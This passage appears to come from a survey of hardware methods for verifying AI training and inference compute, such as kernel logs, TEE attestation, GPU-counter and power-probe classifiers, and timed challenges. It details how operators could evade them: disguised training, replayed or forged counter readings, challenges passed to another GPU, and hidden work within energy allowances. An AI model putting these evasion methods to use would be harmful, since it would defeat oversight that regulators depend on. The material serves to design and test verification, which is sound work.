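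The chance that random rechecking catches falsification depends on how many operations are falsified. Suppose the guarantee processor rechecks a random 1% of operations and always recognises a false one when it rechecks it. Each falsified operation then goes undetected with probability 0.99, so the chance of catching at least one of n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for a single falsified operation, about 50% for 69, and about 99.3% for 500.

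These figures assume that the operator can't predict which operations will be rechecked, and they depend on how thorough each recheck is. If a falsified result is wrong in only a tenth of its entries and the guarantee processor looks at one entry, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of catching at least one of 500 such operations falls to 39%. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip. It could then repeat about 0.5% of the work in full, which would give it about a 93% chance of catching at least one of 500 falsified operations.

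This much random rechecking is plenty for rules about the amount of computing. Five hundred multiplications of the size above come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 can do in well under a second, so an operator who misdescribed a useful amount of training would be caught almost at once. Random rechecking is much weaker when a single operation matters a great deal, such as the final comparison that decides whether a model passed a safety test. The guarantee processor would have to recheck such operations every time.

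Rechecking declared operations, like rerunning declared chats, can't reveal undeclared ones, because the guarantee processor samples only from the declared operations. Reading kernels can reveal them by exposing any kernel that has no matching declaration, but only if the interlock covers every route into the chip and the chip runs only the kernels it receives. The verifier can therefore use recomputation to check that the declared results are correct, and a full record of incoming kernels to check that the list of declared operations is complete. If the verifier doesn't trust the accelerator, it must again look for unexplained use of time, memory or power.

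### How large the log would be

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate how much data dynamic declaration would produce. If an accelerator processes 10 kernels a second and each takes 1 KB to describe, it adds 10 KB a second to the log. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB a second, and a cluster of a million would produce 10 GB a second, more than a solid-state drive can write. They conclude that no single device could hold the whole graph of a large cluster, so the guarantee processors would have to analyse it jointly.

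The figure of 10 kernels a second looks far too low for language models. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it wrote text for a single user on an H100. Each token took 14.83 milliseconds and required about ten kernels in each of the model's 28 layers, or roughly 19,000 kernels a second. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) counted about 840 kernel launches per token for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which took 188 milliseconds to write ten tokens, or about 45,000 launches a second. Faster software could raise the rate further. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports only 5.27 milliseconds per token for Llama-3-8B on chips of the H100's generation.

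Training probably runs fewer kernels per second because its kernels are larger. Reading a long prompt is closer to training than writing a reply is, because the GPU processes thousands of tokens at once. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B took 586 milliseconds to read a prompt of 8,192 tokens. With about 850 launches, that is about 1,450 kernels per second, still 145 times the original estimate. The table rescales the log at the same 1 KB per entry.

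| Basis for the rate | Log entries per second per GPU | Log per GPU | Log for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Llama-3.2-1B reading a long prompt (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | 1,450 | 1.5 MB/s | 145 GB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B writing text (Chen) | 19,000 | 19 MB/s | 1.9 TB/s |
| Llama-3.2-1B writing text (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | 45,000 | 45 MB/s | 4.5 TB/s |
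| Qwen-2.5-7B, one entry per token (Chen) | 85 | 85 KB/s | 8.5 GB/s |

Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to store months of its own log. At 10 KB a second, a month's log takes up 26 GB, which fits on a cheap memory chip. At 19 MB a second, it takes up 49 TB.

Much of the log would be repetition, however. The 8,475 launches in one of Vellaisamy and colleagues' Llama runs involved only 77 different kernel names. The log could describe each kernel once and then refer to it by number, although it would still have to record which blocks of memory each launch used. The last row of the table relies on CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it with a single command. Using CUDA Graphs cut Chen's time per token to 11.78 milliseconds. A log with one entry per replay would be within a factor of ten of the original estimate.

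CUDA Graphs typically require fixed tensor sizes, memory layouts and control flow, so they suit dense models much better than mixture-of-experts models. This makes the log hardest to compress for mixture-of-experts models, which are also the ones that need dynamic declaration, since a static graph can largely describe a dense model. Mixture-of-experts models also need more log entries per token. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 9,305 launches per token for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, 11 times as many as for Llama-3.2-1B.

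### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Some rules need only a summary of the graph. Petrie and Aarne work out one case in detail, a running count of all the FLOP that could have contributed to a piece of data, such as a trained model's weights. It assumes that each interlock already has a reliable count of its own accelerator's FLOP, whether from the chip's performance counters, the kernel code or the power draw. The tally then works as follows:

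1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears any data left in its memory.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets the FLOP count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, its interlock attaches its entire FLOP log, which lists every session ID it knows of and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any session IDs that are new to it. For an ID it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

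The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With separate counts, B's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A adds only B's 1,000 to its own 2,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

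Keeping the higher count works because a session's count never falls. If two logs have different counts for the same accelerator, the higher one is more recent and already includes the lower, so adding them would count the earlier work twice.

A long transmission creates a small loophole, because the accelerator could keep computing after its log has been sent and include the new results at the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and halt the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. New incoming data would wait until the transmission ends. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the errors don't accumulate, because the receiver takes maxima instead of sums.

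Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million accelerators takes up about 30 MB, which is negligible beside the 14 GB of gradients in the earlier fine-tuning example. But the log would be much larger than a message of a few kilobytes, and GPUs that split a model between them exchange data many times per step. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting intermediate nodes summarise groups of accelerators. Sending only the entries that have changed might also help.

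Data from outside the cluster could undermine the whole count. If a developer trains a model up to the limit, saves the weights and loads them into a fresh session as "training data", the count starts again from zero. The interlock therefore records a hash of incoming data, along with the amount. Petrie and Aarne propose two ways of dealing with such data:

- **Explanation.** An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and tracing the sources, and certifies the hash of data that people produced. The verifier then looks for that hash in the log.
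- **Delay.** The cluster accepts only data whose hash was published some time ago, for instance on a public blockchain. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by restarting from saved weights.

A delay of a few seconds might stop separate clusters from secretly training one model together, because they would have to exchange results constantly. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the log kept a running total. A model's weights could hardly enter this way, since even a 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of them.

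The tally tends to overestimate, because it includes everything an accelerator has done since it was last switched on, whether or not that work affected the result. An honest operator would need to restart the machines between jobs to avoid carrying old counts forward. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the tally can also underestimate. If an accelerator generates a thousand practice solutions and sends on only the best, the tally may miss work on attempts that never led to a message. This matters more as developers use more of their computing to generate training data.

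### Logs signed by a trusted execution environment

A developer could produce similar records much sooner with existing hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine. It also holds a secret key, which it can use to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Outsiders can check the signature with a public key. This process is called attestation.

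Petrie and Aarne describe how companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are applying this to AI training. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, together with a temporary key that signs any code or data loaded later. The developer gives the auditor detailed logs, and the signatures are evidence that this software ran on this data on a particular machine. In a more private version, software inside the TEE checks the logs and signs only a certificate that the workload passed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler use, in which the TEE signs readings from a meter on the chip, such as the number of clock cycles, so a regulator can add up the computing used.

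A TEE makes a record harder to fake, but the developer can still run other software that keeps no record. To show that the records are complete, the developer would also have to account for all the time on every chip. FlexHEG's interlock is meant to solve this by ensuring that the guarantee processor detects every use of the accelerator.

The owner's physical access is also a serious weakness. TEEs mostly protect a customer's data from other software on the machine, including the cloud company's. In verification, the machine's owner may be the one who wants to cheat. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and that researchers sometimes find flaws in TEEs that can be exploited without opening the machine. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign any log, including a false one.

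They think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the security of its own chips. For verification between states, they see TEEs as a stopgap while better hardware is being developed, and would prefer to combine them with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence work.

TEEs are also limited in scale. In April 2025, NVIDIA's early-access version worked only within a single server. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still judged that TEEs needed more research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI accelerators. It considered them better suited to limited checks on one GPU than to certifying a full training run, although NVIDIA had said broader multi-GPU support would follow.

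### What has been built

Several pieces of the runtime check exist separately. Confidential computing on a single GPU is a commercial product, and bit-exact recomputation of inference works in experiments. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, a flexHEG prototype could already measure power at high resolution. Kimpson has since shown that a current probe outside the chip can check a coarse declaration, though it measures only electricity, not the operations.

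The full combination of guarantee processor, interlock and dynamically declared graph was still in early design in 2026. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction. Their plan called for $10 million to $100 million, including the cost of 2 to 10 person-years of work to adapt existing tamper-evident enclosures and 10 to 40 to design an open-source guarantee processor. They thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts could be added to existing machines. If chip designers had to build the parts in, Petrie and Aarne estimated that the new accelerators would displace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work.

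Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic graph logging the most valuable part of the software and a major research project in itself. If it runs into a serious obstacle, they suggest keeping the enclosure and the guarantee processor but using a less exact check that classifies workloads by signs such as memory use, communication patterns and power.

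## Reading the GPU's own counters

NVIDIA GPUs already have counters for temperature, power draw and other basic quantities that change with the workload. Software on the host can read them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari investigated whether these readings alone are enough to distinguish training from other work, even when somebody has tried to disguise the training.

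They read nine counters once a second. Two show how busy the GPU and its memory are, and one shows how much memory is in use. The others measure power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the workload. The readings contain no weights, training data or code, so operators should find them easier to share than most of what a verifier might ask for.

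### Separating training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised in some way, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 were workloads such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier labels the readings in 30-second windows. Software calculates 166 features for each window, most of them simple statistics such as the average and spread of each counter. Others describe how the readings change over time, for instance whether power draw rises and falls at regular intervals or how quickly memory fills up at the start.

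A random forest then estimates the probability that the window comes from training. It combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, learned from a different random sample of the labelled windows. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8% accuracy, so much of the useful information seems to lie in combinations of features.

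On pooled data from all nine GPU models, the random forest was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Rahman and Tajdari present this as the result before any training is disguised, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include disguised training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely reduced accuracy, so an alert could follow within seconds of training starting.

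When trained on recordings from eight GPU models and tested on undisguised work on the ninth, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate. But its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50% when it was trained on a single consumer card. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a good variety of chips.

The false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a rate of 3.06% an honest customer's GPU would trigger about 88 alerts a day. The errors would probably cluster on certain workloads, so some honest customers would set off alerts constantly and others never would. False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts when training is rare. If only 1% of the windows on a chatbot cluster came from training, about three-quarters of all alerts would be false. A verifier can raise the classifier's probability threshold for issuing an alert,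 but it would then miss more training.

It is also unclear whether the 3.06% figure applies to chatbots. Commercial chatbot clusters run inference for many users at once, and Rahman and Tajdari list that among the workloads they did not test.

### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier resists deliberate evasion. In each of five rounds, they designed disguises that targeted the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise, each with one to 11 variants.

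Classifiers always detected a family once they had trained on it. A real evader would presumably try something new, so a more informative test is to train the classifier on ordinary work and all but one of the families, then check whether it detects the one left out. The table compares the results with the detection rates before each round's retraining.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on other families |
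|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 (one GPU) | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 (several GPUs) | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

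The pooled accuracy of 98.2% mostly reflects kinds of work that the classifier saw in training. No run appears in both the training and the test data, but the two sets can contain different runs with the same disguise. For disguises absent from the training data, the mean detection rate is 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds. Adding the two families from the fifth round, in which the evader could study the previous round's classifier, lowers the mean to 92.2%.

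These means give every family equal weight, whereas an evader would choose the disguise most likely to work. Among the first 18 families, the hardest to detect was one from the first round, which the classifier caught only 59% of the time. Of the two families in the fifth round, the classifier detected 87% of disguised training that updated the whole model, but only 43% of disguised fine-tuning that trained small added matrices.

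The fifth-round figures may be the most relevant ones for verification between states. Rahman and Tajdari consider that round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But they have released their own classifier and invited people to defeat it. A state would probably insist on inspecting a treaty's monitoring software before allowing it onto its chips, and Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal relies on publishing the whole design.

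A long training run gives the verifier many chances to detect a hidden job. If the classifier flags 43% of a hidden job's windows and 3% of an honest job's, the difference will be obvious within an hour. This doesn't help if a disguise works nearly all the time. Before retraining, the most successful disguise in the fifth round escaped detection 94% of the time. A 6% detection rate is hard to distinguish from the false alarm rate of an honest customer whose work causes more false alarms than average.

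The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging, because large models need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the communication between GPUs during training. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must detect the communication through its effects on other readings. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, compared with 16,000 for Llama 3. The multi-GPU disguises also date from the fourth round, before the evader had access to the classifier. All the disguises worked at the level of PyTorch, but a well-resourced operator could write its own kernels and control much more finely what the chip does at each moment.

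### Does the energy cost of training favour the verifier?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the verifier has a structural advantage, because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An evader can shift the energy use to other times or train less, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. They expect energy to become a more important clue as evaders learn to hide the other clues.

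Training takes three times as much computation per token as serving, but none of the counters measures tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and so does serving 300 million tokens with it. The energy use would be similar, so a verifier who knows only the total can't tell which of the two took place. The verifier would also need a reliable count of the tokens served, and getting one raises the same problem of checking that a declaration is correct and complete.

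How hard the chip is working at a given moment isn't enough to distinguish training from other workloads either. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) of 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. Language models processing prompts in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly.

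They therefore rely on how the readings change over time. They credit measures such as cumulative energy with catching some of the hardest single-GPU disguises. But the version they would deploy starts by separating AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an evader can't succeed just by matching the power level of an inference chip. The final decision then depends on patterns in time, and no law of physics prevents a skilled programmer from changing them.

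The argument is stronger as a claim about how much extra time or hardware evasion requires. Suppose a disguise leaves only a tenth of the cluster's capacity for training. The 3.6-hour fine-tuning job from earlier would take 36 hours, which an evader might easily accept. A run that needs 54 days on 16,000 GPUs would take 540 days, or would need ten times as many GPUs to finish in 54. Rahman and Tajdari consider such overhead unviable for the largest models, which seems plausible, although they don't report how much each disguise slowed training.

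An operator also loses less by disguising training if it has a real use for the remaining capacity. A company that hides training among its paying customers' chats still earns money from those chats, so the disguise mainly causes delay. It could disguise its training much more heavily than a developer who has to generate useless inference as cover.

Some disguises increase power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's total power draw and compared it with the GPU's own reading for 49 workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Four of the families of disguise raised this to 180 to 230 watts because they kept the host processor busy. A power meter outside the machine can detect this increase, which the GPU's counters don't measure.

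### Why the classifier checks only the kind of work

The classifier detects only whether a GPU is training a model, so it suits rules that restrict large training runs but allow inference. If the operator declares that a cluster only serves a chatbot, repeated alerts are evidence against the declaration.

But it would not detect a switch to another model, since that is still inference. It is even less useful when the operator declares training. In the fine-tuning example, it can confirm that the eight GPUs are training something, but not that the model has 7 billion parameters, that the data are the declared data, or that the job is fine-tuning.

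The method also doesn't estimate how much computing was done. Ignoring absolute levels makes the classifier harder to fool, but it discards the readings that would carry information about a job's size. Checking compliance with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, or with any rule about a particular model, therefore requires another instrument.

### Measuring individual kernels

Going by Chen's timings, a GPU writing text can run 19,000 kernels between two NVML readings. NVIDIA also provides profiling tools that measure each kernel separately, which developers use to speed up their software. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these tools, Nsight Compute, to check a model that someone else is running. The method does not need access to the model's weights.

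The measurements include the amount of arithmetic a kernel does and the number of bytes it loads from memory, both of which depend on the model's dimensions. When a model generates text, the GPU must read each weight matrix again for every token. In 16-bit format, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes up about 34 MB and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix about 19 MB. If a cloud company promises a large model but serves a smaller one, the kernels will load fewer bytes than the promised model requires.

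The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks a claim about a model's size by searching for a model that would violate the claim but could have produced the same measurements. If a company claims a minimum size, the software looks for a smaller model, and if it claims a maximum, a larger one. The claim passes if no such model exists.

The tests set the claimed size at 0.75 or 1.25 times the real size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a claim of at least 5.25 billion should pass and a claim of at least 8.75 billion should fail. The tests covered versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an H100 and two consumer cards. For claimed maximums, sept-usc also includes disguises that divide a layer's arithmetic among kernels in unusual ways, but it covers only 14 such cases, all at one small layer size.

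Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so work takes 13 to 54 times as long. At Chen's figure of 14.83 milliseconds per token on an H100, each token would take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. No company could run a chatbot that slowly all the time, so Wave could only be used for occasional spot checks. A dishonest operator that notices the profiler could switch to the declared model until the check ends. The switch takes almost no time if both models are already in memory.

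A check on size also can't distinguish two models with the same architecture. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse doesn't change the dimensions of its matrices, so the original and the fine-tuned copy should produce practically the same measurements.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking the exact computation. It is designed to protect an honest user's GPU programs from attackers who corrupt memory or interfere from another program. It first records each kernel's behavior under secure conditions, including how many instructions the kernel executes and how much memory it reads and writes. During later runs, it compares each kernel with that record and can stop a kernel that deviates.

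GPU workloads never run exactly the same way twice. Other programs compete for the chip, and the scheduler can delay or stretch a kernel, so a recording of a whole program soon stops lining up with its reference. Almusaddar and colleagues insert a tiny marker program before and after every kernel. The marker performs a type of memory operation that ordinary kernels rarely use, which causes a spike in one counter that shows where each kernel starts and ends. Markers can also encode details such as the input size, so the checker can choose the right reference recording.

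On two NVIDIA GPUs, a V100 and an RTX 4060, the system detected four types of attack. In the best cases, under controlled conditions, it caught every attack without a false alarm. But the counters respond too slowly to capture very short kernels, profiling slows the program, and the chip can't record some combinations of counters at the same time. Data centres also often disable access to the counters, because one customer could use them to spy on another. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore propose building the check into the chip, with an average overhead of 4.6%.

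A verifier might use the same approach to check whether declared kernels behave as they did during a supervised run. It would need reference recordings for every kernel and input size, which is more practical for a training run that repeats the same step than for a chatbot whose conversations keep changing. The larger problem is that ShadowScope was designed for program owners who want the check to work. The program itself adds the markers, so a dishonest operator could attach a declared kernel's markers to a different kernel, though that kernel would still have to match the reference. NVIDIA's profiling software also measures only kernels that run in the same context as the profiler, which roughly means within the same program. It would not record a hidden training job in a separate program, except through any effect the job had on the measured kernels.

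### Forged and replayed readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, Wave and ShadowScope all need counter readings that haven't been tampered with, and an outside regulator can't be sure of that when the owner controls the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that even an H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

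Replay is particularly easy. The owner can record the counters during a week of real chatbot traffic, then send the verifier that recording while training a model.

Rahman and Tajdari say a monitoring system needs three hardware-backed safeguards:

1. A protected path for reading the counters, so that the owner's software can't replace the values before the monitor receives them. The monitor could run in a protected area of the GPU's firmware, for example.
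2. A signature on every message to the verifier, made with a key that the hardware protects. Each message must also include a fresh random number from the verifier, which an old recording would lack.
3. Secure boot for the monitoring software, meaning that the hardware checks the software before starting it. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

The safeguards are useful only together. A reading forged before it is signed still gets a valid signature, and an accurate reading doesn't help if the owner has replaced the classifier. ShadowScope's proposed hardware version would help with the first safeguard because it checks the counters on the chip, without the driver, but manufacturers would have to build it into their chips.

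Existing security features may not provide these safeguards against a determined owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors. Others have reverse-engineered NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode and demonstrated practical, low-cost attacks on it. A secure enclosure would make physical attacks harder, but it wouldn't fix firmware flaws.

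A meter outside the machine can partly check the GPU's power counter. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, each additional watt on the counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall during undisguised work, so an owner who forged the power readings would have to keep them consistent with the real consumption. This is not very hard if hidden training and declared inference draw similar amounts of power. An external meter also can't confirm the other eight counters.

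### Timed challenges instead of counters

The scheme in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* is designed to work even if the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a computation, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should be late. Each challenge contains a fresh random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. There are four types:

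- A hash search, in which the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target value. If one input in a billion works, the search takes a billion attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. A hash function that needs a lot of memory makes the search occupy the GPU's memory as well.
- Large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI work.
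- A long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. Additional processors can't shorten the chain, so a prompt answer suggests that the GPU worked on it without interruption.
- A memory test, in which the GPU must hash data that are supposed to be in its own memory. Fetching the data from elsewhere takes longer.

The memory test relies on a GPU reading its own memory much faster than it can load data from the host. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 terabytes a second, so it can read 60 GB in about 20 milliseconds. If the operator has moved that data to the host to make room for a hidden model, loading it back over PCIe, which carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, takes at least 940 milliseconds.

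For the other challenges, the verifier subtracts the normal network delay from the response times and averages them over many rounds. It accepts the result if the average is no more than 1/λ, where λ is the required number of rounds per second. Suppose an idle GPU needs 1.6 seconds for a matrix challenge and the verifier sets λ at 0.5, which allows an average of up to 2 seconds. If hidden work takes up a quarter of the GPU's capacity, the average rises to about 2.1 seconds and the GPU fails. But if hidden work takes up 15%, the average is about 1.9 seconds and the GPU passes, because any allowance for slow but honest responses also leaves room for undeclared work.

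Hash searches need many rounds because their duration depends on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of R rounds has a typical relative error of 1/√R. The error is about 10% after 100 rounds, and reducing it to 2% takes 2,500. Matrix multiplications have more predictable durations and use less power, so they are better suited to frequent checks.

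Some experiments ran the challenges under realistic conditions, such as while a language model served requests on the same GPU. Changes in response time and slow answers to the memory test revealed patterns of GPU use. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes these measurements as heuristic indicators and does not claim that they are proof or that they fully resist a determined adversary.

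The challenges are most useful for GPUs that the operator declares idle. On a GPU serving a chatbot, honest inference and hidden training would both delay answers to the challenges, so the verifier would have to know how much delay the declared work should cause. That brings back the uncertainty about how fast a skilled team could make the declared job run.

Passing a challenge shows only that the GPU was available while the challenge ran. An operator could pause a hidden job, answer at full speed and then resume the job. Unpredictable challenges with short deadlines make this harder, especially if the hidden job occupies memory that the challenge needs. Constant challenges would leave almost no opportunity to cheat, but they would use up capacity that honest operators want to sell, and hash searches use a lot of power and generate a lot of heat.

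The operator could also pass the challenge to another device. CPUs, small GPUs and distant clouds would probably be too slow for the matrix challenges, but an identical GPU in the next rack would be fast enough, because sending a challenge across the room adds almost no time to a computation that takes a second or more. The verifier therefore can't be sure which GPU did the work unless it knows about every comparable GPU nearby.

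## Telling training from inference by a GPU's power draw

A verifier that doesn't trust a GPU's own counters can clamp a probe around the GPU's power cable. The reading never passes through the operator's machine, so the operator can change it only by changing what the GPU does.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried to tell training from inference by the power draw of one NVIDIA H200. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current without touching the wires. The coil took about ten million readings a second, compared with one a second in Rahman and Tajdari's counter study. It doesn't respond to a steady current, so it shows how the current fluctuates but not how much power the GPU uses overall. A regulator would also need access to the hardware, and probably a continuous presence on site.

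### What gives training away

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and Fourier transforms. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and each was recorded doing inference and three common kinds of training. A random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. Most of its 30 features described how fluctuations in the current were spread across frequencies, and none depended on the current's absolute size.

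The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which inference lacks. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, and the current stays fairly even. During the update, the signal dips briefly but deeply and its fluctuations are mostly slow, probably because the GPU spends most of that time waiting for memory.

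Nearly all of the signal was below 20 kHz, so a much slower probe would be enough. At 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95%. With two bytes per reading, this reduces the data from 20 MB to 76 KB a second per GPU, which matters if a verifier has to monitor thousands of them.

However, the inference recordings contain only prefill, in which the GPU reads prompts. A chatbot also writes replies, and memory speed limits that phase, as it seems to limit the optimiser update. A verifier therefore can't use the 97% figure to estimate how often an ordinary chatbot would cause a false alarm.

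### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the disguised training, first with no disguised examples in its training data and then with examples of the other three disguises. The detection ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences between the 17 models. The speed losses are for four of the models and are relative to ordinary training of the whole model.

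| Disguise | Detected with no disguised examples | Detected with examples of the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Training of small added matrices, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

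Training only small added matrices was the hardest disguise to detect because the optimiser update took up about 1% of the five-second recording and barely changed features calculated over its full length. The added rule searches for the dip in power directly and relabels a recording as training if it finds one with enough depth and the right frequencies.

The 98% figure deserves less weight than the other results for unseen disguises, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch this disguise. They also set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms. A new disguise might defeat both the classifier and the rule, which is one reason Kimpson instead fits a model only to declared work.

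### What the lost speed deters

A 28% loss of speed makes training take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take 3.3 times as long. With losses in that range, a 54-day run on 16,000 GPUs would take 75 to 176 days, or would need 22,000 to 52,000 GPUs to finish in 54 days. Either would be a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors.

The smallest loss in the table is also misleading, because the classifier caught that disguise every time. The most successful disguise had a loss of 34–69%, which understates the sacrifice. This disguise trains only small added matrices, which is normally much faster than training the whole model, so an operator who wanted to do that anyway loses more than the table shows. An operator who wanted to train the whole model has to leave most of its weights unchanged, which limits what the model can learn.

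As with disguises aimed at the GPU's counters, the slowdown does little to deter short jobs. The 3.6-hour fine-tuning job would take 5 to 12 hours. A state with plenty of spare chips might also accept the slowdown for a large run, because more chips can make up for lost speed, although they can't make up for leaving most of a model's weights unchanged. If only some GPUs have probes, the operator can avoid the slowdown by training on the others.

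### How energy limits hidden computation

Rules about the amount of computing need a different measurement. Every operation uses some energy, so a meter that records total energy puts a ceiling on the total work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives this ceiling for an operator who is trying to cheat. The energy a chip uses over some period is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀

where C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r_d for declared work and r_h for hidden work, and E₀ covers everything else, such as leakage and cooling.

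The verifier gets E from the meter and C_d from the declaration, but it knows r_d only within a range. The energy per operation depends on the number format, on the chip's voltage, on where the data are stored and even on the values being multiplied, because some values switch more transistors than others. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to allow for the most energy that the declared work could have used. Hidden work therefore escapes notice as long as

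C_h ≤ [(r_max − r_d) × C_d + (E₀max − E₀)] / r_h

The numerator is the energy that the verifier has to allow for but the declared work did not use. Dividing it by the energy per hidden operation gives the number of hidden operations that this energy could power. The ceiling is highest when the declared work, the overhead and each hidden operation use as little energy as possible.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. More declared work can hide more of the energy that hidden work uses, but it leaves less time for hidden work to run. The worst case for the verifier is an intermediate amount of declared work.

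Measurements on an NVIDIA A100 show how the two limits combine. Declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the most efficient hidden 8-bit work used 0.51, and the overhead could vary by 41 watts. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second, it could require up to 287 watts but might require only 144. The 143-watt difference, plus the 41 watts of overhead, is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second. That is about as many as the chip could do at its peak 8-bit speed in the remaining 58% of its time.

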